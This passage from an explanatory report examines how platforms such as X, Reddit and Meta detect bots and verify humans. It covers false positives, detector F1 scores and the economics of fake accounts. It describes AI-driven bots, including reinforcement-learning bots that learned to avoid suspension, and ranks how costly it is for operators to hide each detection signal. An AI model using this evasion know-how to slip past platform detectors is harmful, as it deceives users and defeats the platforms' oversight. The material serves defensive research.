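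Neither X nor Reddit gives a false positive rate in its announcements, so the main public evidence of mistakes is user complaints. In May 2026, X users reported that the site was refusing their posts and replies with a message that the request looked automated. Cubbins describes complaints from long-standing and very active users, and notes that the message is more than a decade old but now seems to affect more people. During the July removals, X flagged one user as spam and restored the account about 12 hours after the user asked for a review.

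Nobody can calculate an error rate from these complaints, because the number of people X blocked is unknown and some of those complaining may be spammers. But they suggest that the most active people are most at risk of being wrongly blocked, since any test based on how much an account posts will put them closest to the cutoff.

DigitalToday reports that Bier said in March that spam on X would soon stop being profitable, but later conceded that tools and algorithms alone can hardly tell bots from real users at scale. He also said that no technology could solve spam replies to cryptocurrency accounts, where perhaps 80% of activity came from bots. X had removed about 1.7 million spam bots over the previous year.

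Meta is more confident, stating that behavioural signals, coordination and links between accounts still expose operations no matter how convincing their AI-written text is, though it doesn't expect this advantage to last. The two companies may be describing different problems, since a single reply under a post gives a platform far less to compare than a network of accounts. Bier's doubts are also somewhat more credible, because a company has little reason to understate how well its own enforcement works.

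### Bots that learn to avoid a detector

Operators change their methods after a block, as Yahoo!'s spammers did in 2007. The review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) argues that this leaves researchers permanently behind, because they start work on a new type of bot only after noticing that existing methods miss it. It estimates that the delay can last several months.

Software can also adapt by itself. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 people recruited online, of whom 86 took an active part. The bots ran four campaigns, each promoting a view on a subject such as a wealth tax or genetically modified food.

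A program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, controlled the bots. It earned points when a bot gained human followers or shifted the opinions of accounts around it, and lost points when a detector suspended a bot. At each step it could have a bot post, like, follow or do nothing. It trained on simulated users before interacting with real ones. Each campaign started with five active bots and had 15 more to activate after suspensions.

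The researchers then ran existing detectors on the accounts and measured F1, the combination of precision and recall used earlier. The table includes two of these detectors, the participants' own reports and, as a baseline, a rule that labels every account a bot.

| Method | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest using behaviour and account data | 0.559 | 0.723 |
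| Language model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.484 | 0.749 |
| Participants' reports | 0.582 | – |
| Calling every account a bot | 0.678 | – |

The last row shows a version of the random forest that was trained on different data and flagged every account. Its precision was 0.513, so about half of the accounts in this test were bots. With that mix, flagging every account gives a higher F1 than either detector had before retraining, and not much lower than they had afterwards. Retraining raised F1 by 0.16 for one detector and 0.27 for the other, but both would still make many mistakes.

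All the detectors scored lower on these bots than on standard test datasets. It's unclear how much of this drop came from the bots' learning, because the detectors were also new to the site. A fair test would include non-adapting bots on the same network.

The gain from retraining is probably an upper limit too. The researchers trained the detectors on four-fifths of the accounts and tested them on the rest, so the detectors learned from labeled bots in the same campaigns as the test accounts, after the bots could no longer adapt. On a real platform, the operator would start training against the new detector. Dawkins and colleagues' text detectors also recovered only partly when trained on the manipulator's own output.

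Human participants earned bonuses for accurate reports, yet they reported only 77 of the 305 accounts and missed 38 of the 80 bots. They did not improve over the five days. The score in the table is inflated because it gives more weight to people who reported accurately in this same experiment, whereas a platform would have to learn beforehand who was reliable.

Several reports were a more reliable sign of a bot than one. Bots made up 26% of all accounts, but 47% of those with one report and 86% of those with four. These figures imply that one report multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by about 2.5, and four reports by about 17. If only one account in a thousand were a bot, four reports would raise the probability to 1.7%. The estimate for four reports is based on only seven accounts.

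Defenders can also train a detector against a bot that adapts. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) describes a language-model bot and a detector trained against each other in rounds. The final detector combines the classifiers from all rounds, weighted equally. It did better on collections of accounts it had not seen, which the study credits to the adversarial training, where each new version of the bot gave the detector more varied examples. A company could use this approach before a real campaign appears, but it helps only if real operators adapt in roughly the ways the simulated bot did.

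### The cost of hiding each signal

An operator with enough time and money can hide almost any single signal, so a defender should consider how hard each one is to hide. An operator can hide some signals with software that is built once and used for any number of accounts, but hiding others takes more time or money for each account. The hardest signals to hide are those that require the operator to give up part of the operation's purpose. The table ranks the signals from easiest to hardest to hide.

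| Signal | What hiding it takes | When the operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A different model or some further training | Once |
| Reply delays and posting times | Delays modelled on human ones | Once |
| Message lengths, turn order and changes within a session | More careful planning of each conversation | Once, plus testing |
| Typing and pointer traces | Software that imitates a person's use of a device | Once, plus repairs when the platform changes |
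| Volume and working hours | Fewer messages, or more accounts | With every message |
| Account age and history | Long preparation, or a supplier's old accounts | With every account |
| Phone numbers, devices and networks | Separate resources for each account | With every account, and again after a ban |
| Shared targets and requests for money | Less attention for the campaign, or less income | By giving up part of the goal |

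The order in the upper half is approximate, since a determined programmer could do all of it within weeks. Imitation may also be incomplete. The political spam, for example, followed a human daily pattern but still spiked at fixed minutes. However, a perfect match to human delays would leave no evidence in latency.

Evidence from removals supports placing devices and accounts near the bottom. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages that ran fake giveaways, and found that a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate share of them. The operators generated the images with AI but did not buy enough devices to keep the accounts separate. The 575,000 idle accounts suggest that old accounts are now sold as a product, which lowers the price for each buyer but doesn't eliminate it.

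Phone numbers cost less where operators can reuse old ones. Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026) reports that Meta closed the 176,000 accounts at the request of Pakistan's telecoms regulator because they ran on deactivated or recycled numbers, a major source of cyber fraud there. Blocking expired numbers from messaging makes new fake accounts more expensive, including those whose behaviour looks human.

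A platform can make spam unprofitable without catching every bot, as WhatsApp argued in 2019. Suppose an account costs £2 to set up and earns 50p a day, so it has to survive four days to pay for itself. If the platform bans a fifth of new accounts at registration, each usable account costs £2.50 and has to survive five days. If the platform bans a usable account on its third day, the operator loses money, even though the account had three days to send messages.

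This reasoning fails when one success is worth a lot. If one account in a thousand is used to defraud a victim of £20,000, each account earns £20 on average, eight times its cost. Bans also deter political operators less, because those operators don't need a profit.

Operators may change their approach when their costs rise. Meta reports that after years of removals, the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, moved from one high-volume operation to a set of smaller, distinct ones. Smaller campaigns reach fewer people but fall below the minimum sizes some coordination detectors require. Meta concludes that disruption raises costs and displaces operators but rarely eliminates them.

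### From detecting machines to asking for a person

If detection can't settle whether an account is a machine, a platform can use it to decide which accounts to ask for confirmation that a person is behind them. Reddit adopted this approach on 25 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), chief executive Steve Huffman announced that permitted bots would carry an "App" label, that Reddit would keep removing harmful bots, and that suspicious accounts might have to confirm that a person runs them. Accounts that fail may face restrictions.

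The label simplifies detection because Reddit no longer has to show that an unlabelled bot deceives or harms anyone. It could also end up on a human's account. PPC Land gives the example of a volunteer moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for routine moderation.

Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* quotes a TechCrunch report that the signals Reddit uses to spot likely bots include how quickly an account tries to write or post. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* also lists activity patterns. Reddit has not published any cutoffs. A 300-character comment that appears five seconds after someone opens the text box implies typing at about 720 words a minute, which is faster than anyone can type, but a person could have pasted it. Reddit also allows people to post AI-written text, and many of them will presumably paste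 it. Speed therefore flags some people who are following the rules, so asking them for proof that they are human makes more sense than banning them.

A check can greatly affect the number of errors. Suppose a platform applies the earlier test, which catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people, to a million accounts that include 1,000 bots. If 98% of the flagged people pass the check, the outcome depends on how many bots also pass because their operators have a person complete it.

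| What happens to flagged accounts | Bots restricted | People restricted | Share of restrictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform bans them all | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Check, 10% of bots pass | 810 | 200 | 80% |
| Check, 50% of bots pass | 450 | 200 | 69% |
| Check, 90% of bots pass | 90 | 200 | 31% |

Even in the last row, nearly 9,800 people avoid a wrongful ban, although most of the bots also avoid a ban. The check still interrupts 9,990 people and 900 bots. Huffman said such requests would be "rare" and would not affect most users, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

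Reddit is considering three kinds of proof, which establish different things:

- **A passkey** is a login key that the user unlocks on a device, for example with a fingerprint or face scan. It shows that somebody was present. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman calls Face ID or Touch ID the most lightweight method. But one person can approve any number of accounts this way.
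- **A third-party biometric service**, such as World ID, aims to show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is.
- **A government identity document** establishes who the person is. Reddit would use outside services for this only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia, and Huffman calls it the least private and least preferred option.

Clara's operator could complete a passkey check for all fifteen accounts in a few minutes. A service that allows one account per person would require fifteen people. Neither check would show who wrote the messages to Tom, because a person can pass it and then let software take over. Reddit accepts this for AI-written posts and aims only to ensure a real person is behind each account.

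X is testing another measure that doesn't require judging each account. Its "second-degree" setting, as DigitalToday describes it, limits replies to an author's followers and their followers. How hard this is for an operator to get around depends on who has to create the link, since anyone can follow a stranger but getting a stranger to follow back takes effort. The setting also blocks replies from real people who have no such connection to the author.

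### Privacy, exclusion and rented identities

Many Reddit users value the site because they can write there without giving their names. Several told Huffman that they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory, whatever the safeguards. Reddit's answer is to use outside services that would neither tell it who a user is nor learn the user's Reddit name or activity. This would reduce the harm from a leak at Reddit, but users would have to trust another company, possibly with a scan of their face. The checks that reveal least about a person are also the easiest for an operator to pass, so better design can't completely remove the conflict between privacy and detection.

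Verification can exclude people who lack a suitable phone or an identity document, or who can't use a face scan. Some people, such as those who dictate or use a screen reader, are also more likely to be asked to verify. The 200 people who fail in the example above would come disproportionately from these groups.

People wrongly flagged as bots also need someone to appeal to. PPC Land describes a Reddit user who had lost an Instagram account after Instagram wrongly flagged it as automated. She sent video recordings of herself but did not get the account back, and she found no way to reach a human reviewer. Others worry that, because Reddit plans to treat comments calling an account a bot as a signal, people could force checks on someone whose views they dislike. Weighing reports by the relationship between the reporting and reported accounts, as WhatsApp does, would help in private chats but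 would help less on a public forum, where most people who read a comment are strangers to its author.

The most serious objection to relying on the checks against determined operators is that a real person can pass any of them and then lend or sell the account. Scam compounds already hold hundreds of workers who could use their own faces and fingerprints to pass, and malware can take over an account whose owner passed long ago. A check shows only that a person was present at that moment, which is weak evidence about a conversation that may last for weeks.

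Limiting each person to one account would still make large operations more expensive. If each of the 42,000 reply accounts that X removed had needed a different person, and each person had charged £10, the operators would have paid £420,000 before posting anything, which might well exceed what the accounts could earn from paid promotions. A fraudster who needs only fifteen accounts would pay £150 and take many times that from one victim. The platform could raise the cost by repeating the check at unpredictable times, so that the person who rented out an account has to be available again, but this would also interrupt honest users more often.
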